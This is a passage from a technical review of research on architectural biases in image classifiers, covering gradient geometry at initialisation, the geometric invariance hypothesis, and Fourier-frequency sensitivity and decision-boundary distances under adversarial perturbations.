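f(x) = Σ ωᵢ max(0, φᵢ·x).

The loss is the sum of squared errors, and all weights start as independent Gaussians with mean zero. As n and the number of inputs D grow, the absolute value of the cosine between Δ₀ and S, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers, approaches 1. So at the start of training, the geometry of a wide network of this kind changes according to the data covariance, and the architecture contributes nothing.

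The proof writes Δ₀ as a sum over pairs of hidden units. The labels drop out because every term with a label contains an odd number of output weights ωᵢ and so averages to zero. A pair of units contributes only if both are active on the training sample x_μ and on the probe input x. In many dimensions, x and x_μ are almost perpendicular, so this condition hardly favours any direction, and the average of φφᵀ over the active units is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Each of the n² − n pairs of different units then contributes a multiple of x_μx_μᵀ, and these add up to S. The n pairings of a unit with itself also contribute a multiple of the identity, which matters less as n grows.

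The proof has two minor errors, neither of which affects the limit. The theorem gives an error rate of 1/(√D·n), but the identity term shrinks only as 1/n relative to the main one. One lemma also treats the probability that a random unit is active on both of two given inputs as uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, but it can't exceed ½ and is close to ¼ in high dimensions. Correcting this changes the constant in front of S.

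Theorem 3.2 concerns a network with one convolutional layer of n channels and no non-linearity, followed by a layer that averages each channel over the whole image. As n grows, the absolute value of the cosine between Δ₀ and GSG approaches 1, with an error that shrinks as 1/n. The proof again counts pairs, this time of channels. Each training sample passes through the matrices that place the filter at its different positions in the image, and summing these matrices on either side of S gives the two factors of G.

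This network has no non-linearity, so averaging the filter outputs over all positions is the same as applying the filters to the average of all the patches in the picture. With 3 by 3 filters, the output depends on only nine combinations of pixels, so G has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues.

The supplement works through an even smaller case, a two-weight filter (θ₁, θ₂) that slides over three inputs:

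f(x) = ½[θ₁x₁ + (θ₁ + θ₂)x₂ + θ₂x₃].

Up to a constant, G has the rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Its eigenvalues are 3 for the direction (1, 2, 1), 1 for (−1, 0, 1) and 0 for (1, −1, 1). Moving the input along (1, −1, 1) never changes the output, whatever θ₁ and θ₂ are. (Another theorem in the supplement describes G for such networks as diagonal, which this example contradicts. The proof of Theorem 3.2 works without that description.)

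The network in the small example cannot represent a boundary that depends on (1, −1, 1). ResNet-18 is not limited in this way, since it learned a straight boundary in any direction in the earlier single-feature experiments when given enough samples. The theorem therefore covers a different case from the circle experiments, where ResNet-18 could represent the boundaries but rarely learned them.

A further theorem in the supplement shows that G is a multiple of the identity matrix for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without pooling or skip connections, so these networks have no built-in preference for any direction. For convolutional networks this is only approximate near the edges of the image, where fewer filter positions overlap. The theorem agrees with the earlier finding that removing pooling made accuracy more even across directions. When the researchers computed G for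 real architectures, LeNet's matrix linked neighbouring pixels, and those of ResNet-18 and a vision transformer had a periodic structure.

### The first conjecture and the direction of change

Both theorems cover simple networks at the first instant of training. Movahedi and colleagues extend them in two conjectures. In Conjecture 1, they propose that for any architecture trained with squared error, Δ₀ is highly correlated with GSG, and that G_t therefore approaches GSG early in training.

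The second half does not follow from the theorems. The change has a minus sign in both proofs, as in the linear model, but the theorems state only its absolute value. A random network returns random scores, which the squared-error loss first pulls towards zero, so the slopes shrink along the directions of GSG. For a network without preferred directions, subtracting a multiple of S from G would make G_t less correlated with S.

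The labels push the slope in a consistent direction, but the random starting slopes oppose this push as often as they support it, so its first-order effect averages to zero. The remaining effect grows with the square of the time, and in the linear model it adds (t²/σ⁴) G bbᵀ G to the average geometry. If the labels are random, bbᵀ equals S on average, so this term also has the form GSG. With real labels, it depends on b, the one direction in which the data correlate with the labels.

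The researchers tested Conjecture 1 on CIFAR-2, their two-class version of CIFAR-10, in which networks classify pictures as showing an animal or not. They used 5,000 pictures per class and four networks: a fully connected one with two hidden layers of 100 units, LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. They estimated G from 10,000 random networks and G_t from 25 trained ones. Early in training, G_t became more correlated with GSG. Its correlation with GSG was clearly higher than with S for the three structured architectures, but the two correlations were almost identical for the fully connected network.

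This rise probably reflects the part of the change that grows with t², because the theorems describe only the first instant and predict a change in the opposite direction. The paper compares the correlations with 0.02, the typical cosine between random vectors in 3,072 dimensions. That baseline is too low because G_t and GSG both depend on the same G from the start, and neither has negative eigenvalues, so their cosine can't be negative. The comparison between GSG and S is stronger evidence.

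They repeated the test with random labels, replacing the transformer with VGG-11, and saw the same behaviour. The supplement also proves that Δ₀ does not depend on the labels for any network with a single Gaussian output layer and a squared-error loss. The early change in geometry therefore depends on the images and the architecture, not on the labels.

### The geometric invariance hypothesis

Conjecture 2 extends the claim to the whole of training. Under this conjecture, the leading eigenvectors of Δ_t always lie in the space spanned by the leading eigenvectors of GSG. Training would then leave the geometry unchanged in directions that G hardly covers, which is the geometric invariance hypothesis (GIH).

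Here invariance means that the slopes stay the same during training, not that the prediction stays the same when the input moves. The two usually occur together because the unfavoured directions are those with small slopes at the start. If these slopes stay small while others grow, the boundary ends up relatively far away in the unfavoured directions. According to the paper, the invariance is a matter of degree. The eigenvalues of G decline gradually, so the geometry changes more slowly in directions further down the ranking, and the conjecture does not specify where the leading directions end.

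To test the GIH, the researchers trained networks on two sets of Gaussian data with random labels. The first set had a covariance proportional to G, so the data varied most in the favoured directions. The second set's covariance had the same eigenvalues in reverse order, so the data varied most in the unfavoured directions. The two sets are rotations of each other, so they would be equally hard for a training method without preferred directions.

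They tracked geometric velocity, their term for one minus the correlation between the average geometries at consecutive measurements. On the reversed data, the geometry changed very little, as GSG predicts. If G has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, then GSG has eigenvalues 1 and 0.000001 for the first dataset, and 0.01 and 0.0001 for the reversed one. The predicted change is a hundred times smaller for the reversed data, and most of it is still in the favoured direction, where those data hardly vary.

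When the researchers trained ResNet-18 on 10,000 to 100,000 samples, the effect weakened as the dataset grew, and the network also fitted the random labels of the reversed data better. They suspected that the extra training steps were the cause, since a larger dataset means more steps per epoch. When they increased the batch size to keep the number of steps constant, the difference between the two datasets returned.

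Their explanation is that many steps move the weights far from their starting values, after which the network follows its current geometry rather than its initial one. This weakens Conjecture 2 considerably. Under Conjecture 2, the initial geometry limits the changes throughout training, but in this experiment the limit held only for a certain number of steps. If a later geometry can replace G, the GIH no longer predicts much from the architecture alone, because the data also shape that later geometry.

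### Labels along favoured and unfavoured directions

The next experiments concern accuracy on new samples. The researchers relabelled CIFAR pictures by their content along one direction u, with three rules of increasing complexity:

- linear: the sign of x·u + b
- quadratic: the sign of (x·u)² + b
- sinusoidal: the sign of sin(x̄·u) + b, where x̄ is a normalised picture

The linear rule gives one flat boundary, the quadratic rule two parallel ones and the sinusoidal rule a series of parallel ones. The vector u was taken from the eigenvectors of GSG in descending order of eigenvalue. Training was tuned so that LeNet, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer all reached 100% accuracy on their training images. Test accuracy still fell with the eigenvalue for all three rules, and it fell more sharply for the more complex rules.

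The noise in the labels may have caused much of this decline. To imitate labelling errors, the researchers added Gaussian noise to each picture before computing its label, with 0.2 times the variance of the colour channel. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions hold 95% of the variance, so the other 2,856 have only about 0.05 times the average variance each. In those directions, the noise has almost four times the variance of the picture's content. If that content is roughly Gaussian, a linear label computed with the noise matches the noise-free label for only about 65% of the pictures. Eigenvectors of GSG with small eigenvalues tend to be directions of this kind, so accuracy would decline along the ranking even for a network with no bias towards particular directions.

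A second version of the experiment avoids this problem by using synthetic data that vary about equally in every direction. The samples are

x = εαu + w,

where α is a standard Gaussian number and w is noise of standard deviation 1 perpendicular to u. The three rules are the same, but u now runs through the eigenvectors of G. The fully connected network did about equally well in every direction. The accuracy of LeNet, ResNet-18 and the transformer followed the eigenvalues. This is the best evidence in the paper that the architecture's preferences extend to curved boundaries and to boundaries in several pieces, since nothing about the data changes except their orientation.

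The signal size, ε, differed between networks. For the sinusoidal rule, it was 2.1 for the fully connected network and LeNet, but 5.0 for ResNet-18 and the transformer. The curves therefore show how each network's accuracy varies with direction, but they don't show which network is better.

The researchers' method of estimating G is also partly circular. The theory uses standard Gaussian probe inputs, but they drew probes from a much narrower distribution, with a standard deviation between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵. They chose this range because the eigenvalues then correlated best with the gap between training and test accuracy in this same synthetic experiment, so some of the agreement between eigenvalues and accuracy must come from this choice. They also replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth version of it, because ReLU caused numerical problems. The 2020 estimates of the NADs had used finite differences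 with very long steps. Because the two studies found a similar relationship with very different procedures, it is less likely that the tuning produced it.

The researchers also tested whether the effect depends on the training conditions. They shrank LeNet until it had about as many weights as training samples (50,000), and its accuracy still followed the eigenvalues. ResNet-18 showed the same preference at learning rates from 0.001 to 1.0, although it generalised worst at the lowest rate. Longer paths through weight space had let the network fit labels in unfavoured directions, but larger learning rates did not remove its preference on test data.

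### A circle against a straight line

Simplicity bias predicts that a network will choose a linear feature over a circular one. In the data for the next experiment, both features predict the label perfectly:

x = εyu₁ + z_y + w.

The first term separates the classes along u₁ with a flat boundary. The second, z_y, lies on a circle in the plane of u₂ and u₃, and its radius depends on the class. The noise w covers the remaining directions. The researchers placed the circles in a favoured plane and moved u₁ down through the eigenvectors of G.

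When u₁ was a favoured direction, the networks used only the linear feature. Their accuracy was perfect on the linear feature and no better than guessing on the circles. As u₁ moved towards the unfavoured directions, the networks relied more and more on the circles, learning a curved boundary instead of a flat one that would have worked equally well.

LeNet and ResNet-18 had already relied on photographs rather than a planted linear signal when the signal lay along a late NAD. The circles give a cleaner comparison because both features are known exactly and either is enough to classify the data. The result does not contradict Shah and colleagues, who tested simplicity bias with randomly rotated features and did not vary their rank in the architecture's ordering. When two features have similar rank, networks still learn the simpler one. The rank at which the networks switch features presumably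 depends on ε and the radii of the circles, since a feature's size also affects how quickly a network learns it.

### Removing directions and pictures

If a network can hardly use its unfavoured directions, removing them from the data should reduce its accuracy only slightly. The researchers found directions in which CIFAR-2 images vary a lot but G is small, and removed them step by step from the training and test images. For comparison, they removed random directions that accounted for about the same share of the variance. LeNet, ResNet-18 and the transformer lost less accuracy when the low-G directions were removed than when the random ones were.

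The comparison equalises the variance but not the number of directions. A random direction also nearly always includes a small part of the favoured ones, so deleting random directions is bound to remove something the network uses. A stricter control would delete directions with the same variance and a large value of G.

In the other practical test, they gave each CIFAR-10 training picture x a score,

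score(x) = (x/‖x‖)ᵀ G (x/‖x‖),

which measures how much of the picture lies in the favoured directions. They then trained networks after deleting either the lowest-scoring pictures or the same number of random ones. The table gives the average test accuracy over five runs.

| Network | Pictures deleted | 10% deleted | 30% deleted | 50% deleted | 70% deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
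| LeNet | Random | 65.0% | 61.7% | 56.6% | 52.4% | 45.1% |
| LeNet | Lowest score | 65.9% | 62.5% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 45.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Random | 78.6% | 75.8% | 71.8% | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Lowest score | 79.6% | 77.0% | 73.2% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| Vision transformer | Random | 62.0% | 57.5% | 51.5% | 45.5% | 35.6% |
| Vision transformer | Lowest score | 62.9% | 58.4% | 52.2% | 46.5% | 36.2% |

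Deleting pictures by score gave higher accuracy than deleting them at random in all 27 comparisons (nine deletion rates for each of three networks), by 0.6 to 2.0 points. For ResNet-18, deleting 30% of the pictures by score gave 77.0%, about the same as deleting 20% at random (76.8%), so using the score made it possible to delete about another tenth of the training set with similar accuracy. Movahedi and colleagues call the difference "somewhat modest". They point out that the score doesn't account for whether a picture's content in the favoured directions helps identify its class, or whether the picture contains a rare feature.

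### Normalisation, scale and later work

The networks trained on photographs had no normalisation layers because the researchers found the normalised version of G too difficult to compute. Batch normalisation rescales internal values according to the data, which makes G depend on how much each patch of the training pictures varies. The data then help determine the preferred directions from the first step, so the separation between architecture and data becomes less clear. The supplement gives bounds for the effect on G in a small convolutional network. Without normalisation, the researchers' ResNet-18 reached 78.6% on CIFAR-10 with nine tenths of the training pictures, while an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 90.05% in the 2020 margin study. The training settings differed too, but the photograph experiments clearly tested a weaker network than the ones people use.

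The paper also lists as a limitation that its theory covers only networks with one or two hidden layers, mostly in the limit of large width and input size. The experiments used networks with a few million weights and datasets with about 5,000 images per class. The researchers make no claims about large-scale datasets, foundation models, regression or reinforcement learning.

In their work on generative models, Floros and colleagues computed the average geometry only for random networks, so their results neither support nor contradict the claim that it stays fixed in some directions during training. But they help explain where its structure comes from. They prove that for a transformer, which cuts a picture into patches, the average geometry has at most as many distinct eigenvalues as there are patches. A 16 by 16 picture cut into 4 by 4 patches has 256 directions but at most 16 distinct eigenvalues,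 so the network treats many directions exactly alike. In their convolutional network, the standard method of resizing internal images was enough to cause a visible asymmetry. They also found that the choice of probe inputs mattered little and used an input of zeros, so the narrow probes of the GIH experiments seem less like a special choice.

Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence on how training reshapes input space in *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* They studied how much a network's internal features stretch or shrink small regions of the input space. In infinitely wide networks with random weights, this stretching is highly symmetric. Training on classification breaks the symmetry and magnifies the areas along the decision boundary, and the same happens in deep networks trained on images. This fits the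 account of fully connected networks in Theorem 3.1, where the geometry starts without preferred directions and the data then shape it. The GIH includes the further claim that in residual networks and transformers, this reshaping can reach only some of the directions in which the data differ.

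## Directional sensitivity of trained image classifiers

The evidence that architecture favours some input directions comes mostly from planted signals, relabelled pictures and networks with random weights. If these preferences matter in practice, they should also show up in networks trained on ordinary pictures. For convolutional networks, the waves of the Fourier basis are the obvious directions to test because of how convolution works.

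### Why convolution singles out waves

A convolutional layer slides a filter h along its input x, so that output n is y[n] = Σ h[m] x[n − m]. Suppose the N positions wrap around at the edges and the input is a wave of frequency k, x[n] = exp(2πikn/N). Then

y[n] = ĥ[k] · x[n], with ĥ[k] = Σ h[m] exp(−2πikm/N).

When a convolutional filter is applied to a wave, the output is the same wave multiplied by a constant. For example, the filter (−1, 2, −1) multiplies a uniform input by 0, a wave that repeats every four pixels by 2, and the finest pattern, which repeats every two pixels, by 4. Three such layers in a row multiply these inputs by 0, 8 and 64.

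Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, prove that for a stack of convolutional layers with many channels and no non-linearity, the input change that disturbs the output most is always a single wave, with some mix of the colour channels. This still holds with skip connections, and with normalisation layers once training is over. If the network shrinks its feature maps by striding or average pooling, the most disturbing change combines the few waves that the shrinking maps to the same frequency.

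The proof does not cover max pooling or non-linear units. It also concerns the internal response, while the label depends on how the last layer combines that response. Even in a linear network, the shortest path to the boundary can mix many waves. The proof also does not show which frequencies the network will be sensitive to, since the factors ĥ[k] depend on the learned filters.

### One wave added to every picture

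Tsuzuku and Sato added the same wave to every picture and measured the fooling rate, the share of a trained network's predicted labels that changed. They chose the wave by trying every frequency on a batch of pictures and keeping the most effective one. The attack needs only the network's predicted labels, not its weights.

Each cell below gives the fooling rate of random noise, then that of the best wave. Each input value could change by at most 10/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 30/255 on the others. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes.

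| Dataset | LeNet | WideResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1% / 0.4% | 55.8% / 90.2% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.1% / 0.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.4% / 12.5% | 11.4% / 48.1% | 8.3% / 83.7% | 12.6% / 56.9% |
| SVHN | 3.1% / 64.9% | 5.2% / 90.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 4.6% / 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% / 63.3% | 8.1% / 82.3% | 6.8% / 72.2% | 5.4% / 50.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% / 83.4% | 26.4% / 93.7% | 25.9% / 95.8% | 22.5% / 72.3% |

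A wave with a peak of 10/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.5 in a CIFAR-10 image. So for 82.3% of the images, the WideResNet's decision boundary lies within about 1.5 of the image along one direction, the same for every image. Changing a single pixel by up to its full range, a change of similar length, flipped almost no labels.

On ImageNet, the same wave changed between 34.6% and 49.7% of the labels across four different networks with a limit of 10/255, and between 62.3% and 76.3% with a limit of 20/255. Random noise within the smaller limit changed at most 11.5%. An earlier method, which uses a network's weights to optimise one fixed change for many pictures, reached 45.5% to 64.8%. The wave changed 66% to 78% as many labels as this method, depending on the network.

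A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units had no comparable sensitive waves on most of the datasets. Tsuzuku and Sato take this as support for their argument from convolution. The table also shows that architecture alone does not decide the matter. The best wave changed 72.2% of VGG's labels on CIFAR-10 and none on SVHN. (A fooling rate of exactly zero is ambiguous, since a network that returned the same label for every picture would also score zero.)

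The networks were sensitive to different frequencies on different datasets. On ImageNet they were sensitive to low and middle frequencies and tolerated high-frequency waves fairly well. The waves they were sensitive to also lay close together in frequency, which Tsuzuku and Sato attribute to the size of the filters. A 3 by 3 filter trained to respond strongly to one wave also responded strongly to waves of nearby frequencies.

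### The same architecture under different training

Sensitivity to waves could come from training as well as from convolution. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained three copies of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10: one on ordinary pictures, one on pictures with Gaussian noise added, and one with adversarial training. They then added a wave with an ℓ2 norm of 4 to 1,000 test pictures, one frequency at a time, and plotted the error rate for each frequency.

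The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training both made the network far less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the very lowest. Since the three networks share an architecture, the differences between their maps must come from the training.

The pattern carried over to realistic damage to pictures. The table gives average accuracy over five levels of severity.

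| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise (mostly higher frequencies) | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Fog (low frequencies) | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Reduced contrast (low frequencies) | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |

On ImageNet, the ordinary ResNet-50 was again sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies tested. The test covered only the 63 by 63 lowest frequencies of a 224 by 224 image, less than a third of the range in each direction, so the highest frequencies tested are in the lower middle of the full spectrum. The result is therefore compatible with the robustness to high frequencies that Tsuzuku and Sato found. The two studies agree on the frequencies they both cover, and both fit the margin curves, in which ImageNet networks have their nearest boundaries at low frequencies.

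A map of a classifier's sensitivity to single waves does not show how it responds to combinations of them. Yin and colleagues trained a network on pictures with random noise whose average strength at each frequency matched that of fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on pictures with the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Real fog has a spatial structure that the noise lacks, and robustness to individual waves evidently does not guarantee robustness to a structured change made from the same waves.

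Convolution can make sinusoidal waves the natural directions of a classifier's sensitivity, while training determines which of those waves matter. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of the input gradient, which doesn't require an adversarial attack. They found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

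### Small filters and high frequencies

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, make a more specific claim about architecture. They start from earlier theory showing that training linear convolutional networks whose filters are as wide as the image favours solutions that use few frequencies, but not high ones in particular.

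Filters used in practice are too small to separate frequencies sharply. One that spans three positions can cancel at most two frequencies exactly, so it cannot keep a low band and remove everything above it. Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that small filters therefore push a network's sensitivity towards high frequencies. Mathematically, small filters only force the sensitivity to spread across frequencies. It presumably spreads upwards because most of the content of photographs is at low frequencies.

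In networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the share of high-frequency energy in the learned weights rose as the filters shrank from 32 pixels to 3, and it rose more in deeper networks. Adversarial perturbations found with projected gradient descent (PGD) followed the same pattern. A locally connected network, which does not share its filters between positions, had much less high-frequency energy, so the effect needs both small filters and shared weights.

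Researchers also added a signal for each class to one ring of the Fourier spectrum in both the training and test images. The table gives the accuracy of linear networks with three hidden layers. Without the signal, these kinds of linear networks score 35% to 41%.

| Network | Low-frequency signal | Middle-frequency signal | High-frequency signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100.0% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
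| Convolutional, full-width filters | 100.0% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Locally connected, small windows | 100.0% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Convolutional, small filters | 100.0% | 94.2% | 98.5% |

The networks all compute linear functions of the picture, so the large differences between them come from how training finds a solution. The signal was a thousand times weaker at high frequencies than at low ones, to match the strength of the pictures' content, so only comparisons within a column are fair. This result need not conflict with the analysis of pooling, under which low frequencies have the advantage. That advantage arises because averaging in pooling layers weakens high frequencies, and the paper describes these small networks as plain stacks of convolutions.

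Results on CIFAR-100 matched those on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST the attacks had similar spectra for every architecture. Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute this to a lack of useful high-frequency information in MNIST. This explanation cannot be right as stated, because in the margin study a ResNet-18 trained on digits without their low frequencies still labelled almost all of them correctly. More likely, the low frequencies were enough on their own to classify the digits.

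### Convolutional networks and transformers

Vision transformers have almost no convolutions, so on this account their adversarial perturbations should contain less high-frequency energy. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers with patches 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide on CIFAR-10, and the PGD perturbations for all three had a larger share of their energy at low frequencies than those for a ResNet-18. Larger patches shifted the energy to still lower frequencies. Giving each patch its own embedding weights, which removes the only convolution-like step, had the same effect.

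The compared networks may be less closely matched in accuracy than they appear. According to the text, training of the ResNet-18 stopped near 80% accuracy, the transformers' level, but a table in the supplement lists the network at 92%. The same table lists a fully connected network at 52%. This is also a reason for caution about Tsuzuku and Sato's comparison, because disturbing a feature cannot fool a network that never learned it.

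The transformers were no safer, and PGD succeeded on at least 99.7% of the pictures for every one of them. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of the ways transformers fail, reports similar results from later work, with both kinds of network close to zero accuracy under strong attacks. Transformers also depend heavily on the phase of low-frequency waves, meaning where their crests fall, and are more vulnerable than ResNets to attacks that shift it. An ensemble of a transformer and a large ResNet resists attacks built without access to its weights better than a single model does, because the same change rarely fools both. This suggests that the two architectures have their nearby decision boundaries in partly different directions.

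Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, used filtering to find which frequencies make adversarial attacks effective. They attacked four convolutional networks and three transformers, kept only the low frequencies of each attacked picture, and then added higher ones step by step. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the attacked pictures rose with the bandwidth, peaked at around 40% and then fell to zero. At low bandwidth, these networks were about equally accurate on attacked and ordinary pictures, so the low frequencies of the attack did little damage. Transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked pictures at low bandwidth. The difference between architectures also appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and for four kinds of attack.

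Part of the gap may come from image resizing. The transformers they tested usually take images 224 pixels wide. If Chen and colleagues enlarged the 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images to that size, everything in the original images would fall in the lowest seventh of the frequency scale, and attacks would look low-frequency for that reason alone.

Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering out the middle and high frequencies can protect convolutional networks. Their test does not establish this, since they computed each attack on the full picture and filtered it afterwards. Yin and colleagues had pointed out in 2019 that an attacker who searches only the low frequencies should find errors there easily. Filtering an attack shows which frequencies that attack relied on, but the decision boundary may be almost as close in other frequencies.

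### Searching for the nearest directions

Wave experiments fix the directions in advance, while the search by Paiton and colleagues for successive perpendicular directions finds them separately for each picture. Their 100 CIFAR-10 pictures were ten from each class that their networks labelled correctly. For direction number m, they looked for the change δ that minimises

1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖,

where L is the network's loss for the true class and κ is a weight that they set by binary search. The change had to flip the label, keep every pixel within its legal range and be perpendicular to the m − 1 changes already found. They stopped at 50. Like DeepFool, the search can only overestimate the distances, and an error in an early direction affects the later ones.

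The supplement lists accuracy at various lengths for the first ten directions, so readers can calculate how many of the 100 pictures have a boundary within a given length. The ordinary network and the adversarially trained one are both ResNet-50s, and the adversarial training radius was 0.5.

| Length of the change | Ordinary, direction 1 | Ordinary, direction 10 | Adversarial, direction 1 | Adversarial, direction 10 |
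|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For the ordinary network, the median distance in the tenth direction is less than two and a half times that in the first. Distances keep rising up to the fiftieth direction, but more and more slowly, with most of the growth in the first few directions.

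A linear classifier could not produce this result. With ten classes, it has nine score gaps between the true class and the others, and their gradients span at most nine dimensions. Once nine perpendicular directions cover those dimensions, no change perpendicular to all nine can flip the label. The tenth direction would have an infinite margin, but the ordinary ResNet-50's boundary is within 0.25 in that direction for 89 of the 100 pictures. Its boundaries must bend, or its gradient must change, even over such short distances.

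A decision boundary can be close to an image along each of 50 axes but far away in the directions between them, so Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions inside each subspace and used binary search to find the boundary along each. The distances increased smoothly with the number of dimensions, and most were not much greater than those along the axes. For a few images, the boundary was much further away between two axes. The average distances are probably somewhat low, because the researchers excluded every boundary point outside the valid pixel range, and distant points are the most likely to fall outside it. For the ordinary network, as few as 40% of the sampled directions remained.

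Paiton and colleagues conclude that the results contradict the older ideas that adversarial examples are isolated points and that they come from sharp protrusions of the boundary. They favour the view that adversarial examples fill large, continuous regions around each picture. The evidence against isolated points is strong for these networks, since random mixtures of the directions also reach the boundary nearby.

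They also measured how sharply the boundary curves, using 50 of the pictures and only the first ten directions for each. Near a picture, the ordinary network's boundary tended to bow away from the picture, and it curved more within these ten directions than within random subspaces. Adversarial training flattened the boundary. This agrees with earlier work that linked curvature to vulnerability.

### The controls

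The supplement checks several possible sources of error. Ten repetitions of the random sampling, each with 100 directions around one picture, gave mean distances that varied by less than 1%. Across five networks trained on MNIST from different starting weights, the distances varied less than they did across pictures. For CIFAR-10, the researchers relied on the MNIST result and trained each model only once.

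Some earlier studies estimated how many directions lead to a nearby decision boundary by building perpendicular changes to an image and then clipping the altered pixels to the legal range. Clipping reduces the angles between the changes. When Paiton and colleagues applied this procedure to 100 digits, no pair of changes remained exactly perpendicular. Their own search avoids the problem by requiring perpendicular changes and legal pixel values at the same time.

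They tested their curvature formula on spheres, whose curvature is one over the radius in every direction along the surface, and the results matched almost exactly. They report that two older formulas fail this test. The one from Moosavi-Dezfooli's doctoral thesis leaves the gradient unnormalised and does give wrong values. The case against the other, which Poole and colleagues published in 2016, is weak. In every row of the test, its average error equals the true curvature divided by the number of dimensions, which is the error that results when all the curvatures along the surface are right and the average includes an extra zero for the direction perpendicular to it.

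The search found 50 directions for every CIFAR-10 picture, but fewer than 30 for more than 95% of MNIST pictures. This difference fits the margin curves, in which MNIST networks used a narrower part of the spectrum. But most pixels in an MNIST digit are already at the edge of the legal range, so the limit on pixel values may have stopped the search before it found all the nearby boundaries. The margin study avoided this problem by letting pixel values leave the range.

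### Whether training matters more than architecture

Paiton and colleagues repeated the analysis with a WideResNet-70-16, using both ordinary and adversarial training. The two ordinarily trained networks had almost the same distances to the decision boundary. With adversarial training, the WideResNet's boundary was further away, as expected from its higher accuracy under attack. Both differences between architectures were far smaller than the difference between ordinary and adversarial training, and the researchers conclude that the training method affects the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture does.

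However, both architectures are residual networks, and all four CIFAR-10 networks learned the same ten classes. The comparison omits the architectures that differed most in other experiments, such as fully connected networks, transformers and LeNet. In the paper's results, one effect of adversarial training also varied with architecture. The wrong classes around pictures of cats became more varied in the ResNet-50, where the entropy of their distribution rose from 1.56 to 1.97, and less varied in the WideResNet, where it fell from 1.53 to 1.41.

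A more basic limit is that the measurement gives the distance to the boundary but not its direction. Placing a fixed rotation of the input, such as the frequency swap, in front of any network changes all the directions in which its boundary is near, but leaves its list of distances the same, apart from the effect of limits on pixel values. Two architectures could therefore have identical distance curves and completely different preferred directions, so the similarity of the two ResNets is not evidence against a directional inductive bias.

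### Fifty directions out of 3,072

Boundaries close to a picture in 50 perpendicular directions are compatible with the claim that networks form boundaries only along discriminative directions and are nearly invariant elsewhere, because 50 directions are only 1.6% of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture. By the rule for random directions, the boundary should be about √3,072, or 55, times as far away along a randomly chosen direction as along the nearest one. For the ordinary ResNet-50, that is a distance of more than 5.

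CIFAR-10 could also have 50 discriminative directions, since its images vary appreciably along about 200 directions and the networks in the margin study used the whole spectrum. The 50 directions can differ from image to image, although Tsuzuku and Sato's results with waves show that some sensitive directions are common to most images.

The conflict would be real if the boundary were close in directions that carry no information about the label. Paiton and colleagues did not test this, but one could do so with the method of Ilyas and colleagues, for example by relabelling pictures shifted along the fortieth direction and checking whether a new network trained on them can classify ordinary pictures. Paiton and colleagues list the link between their directions and features that carry label information as future work. Any invariance would have to lie beyond the fiftieth direction. Their search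 could in principle continue past that point, but each new direction adds a constraint, and computing time set the limit.
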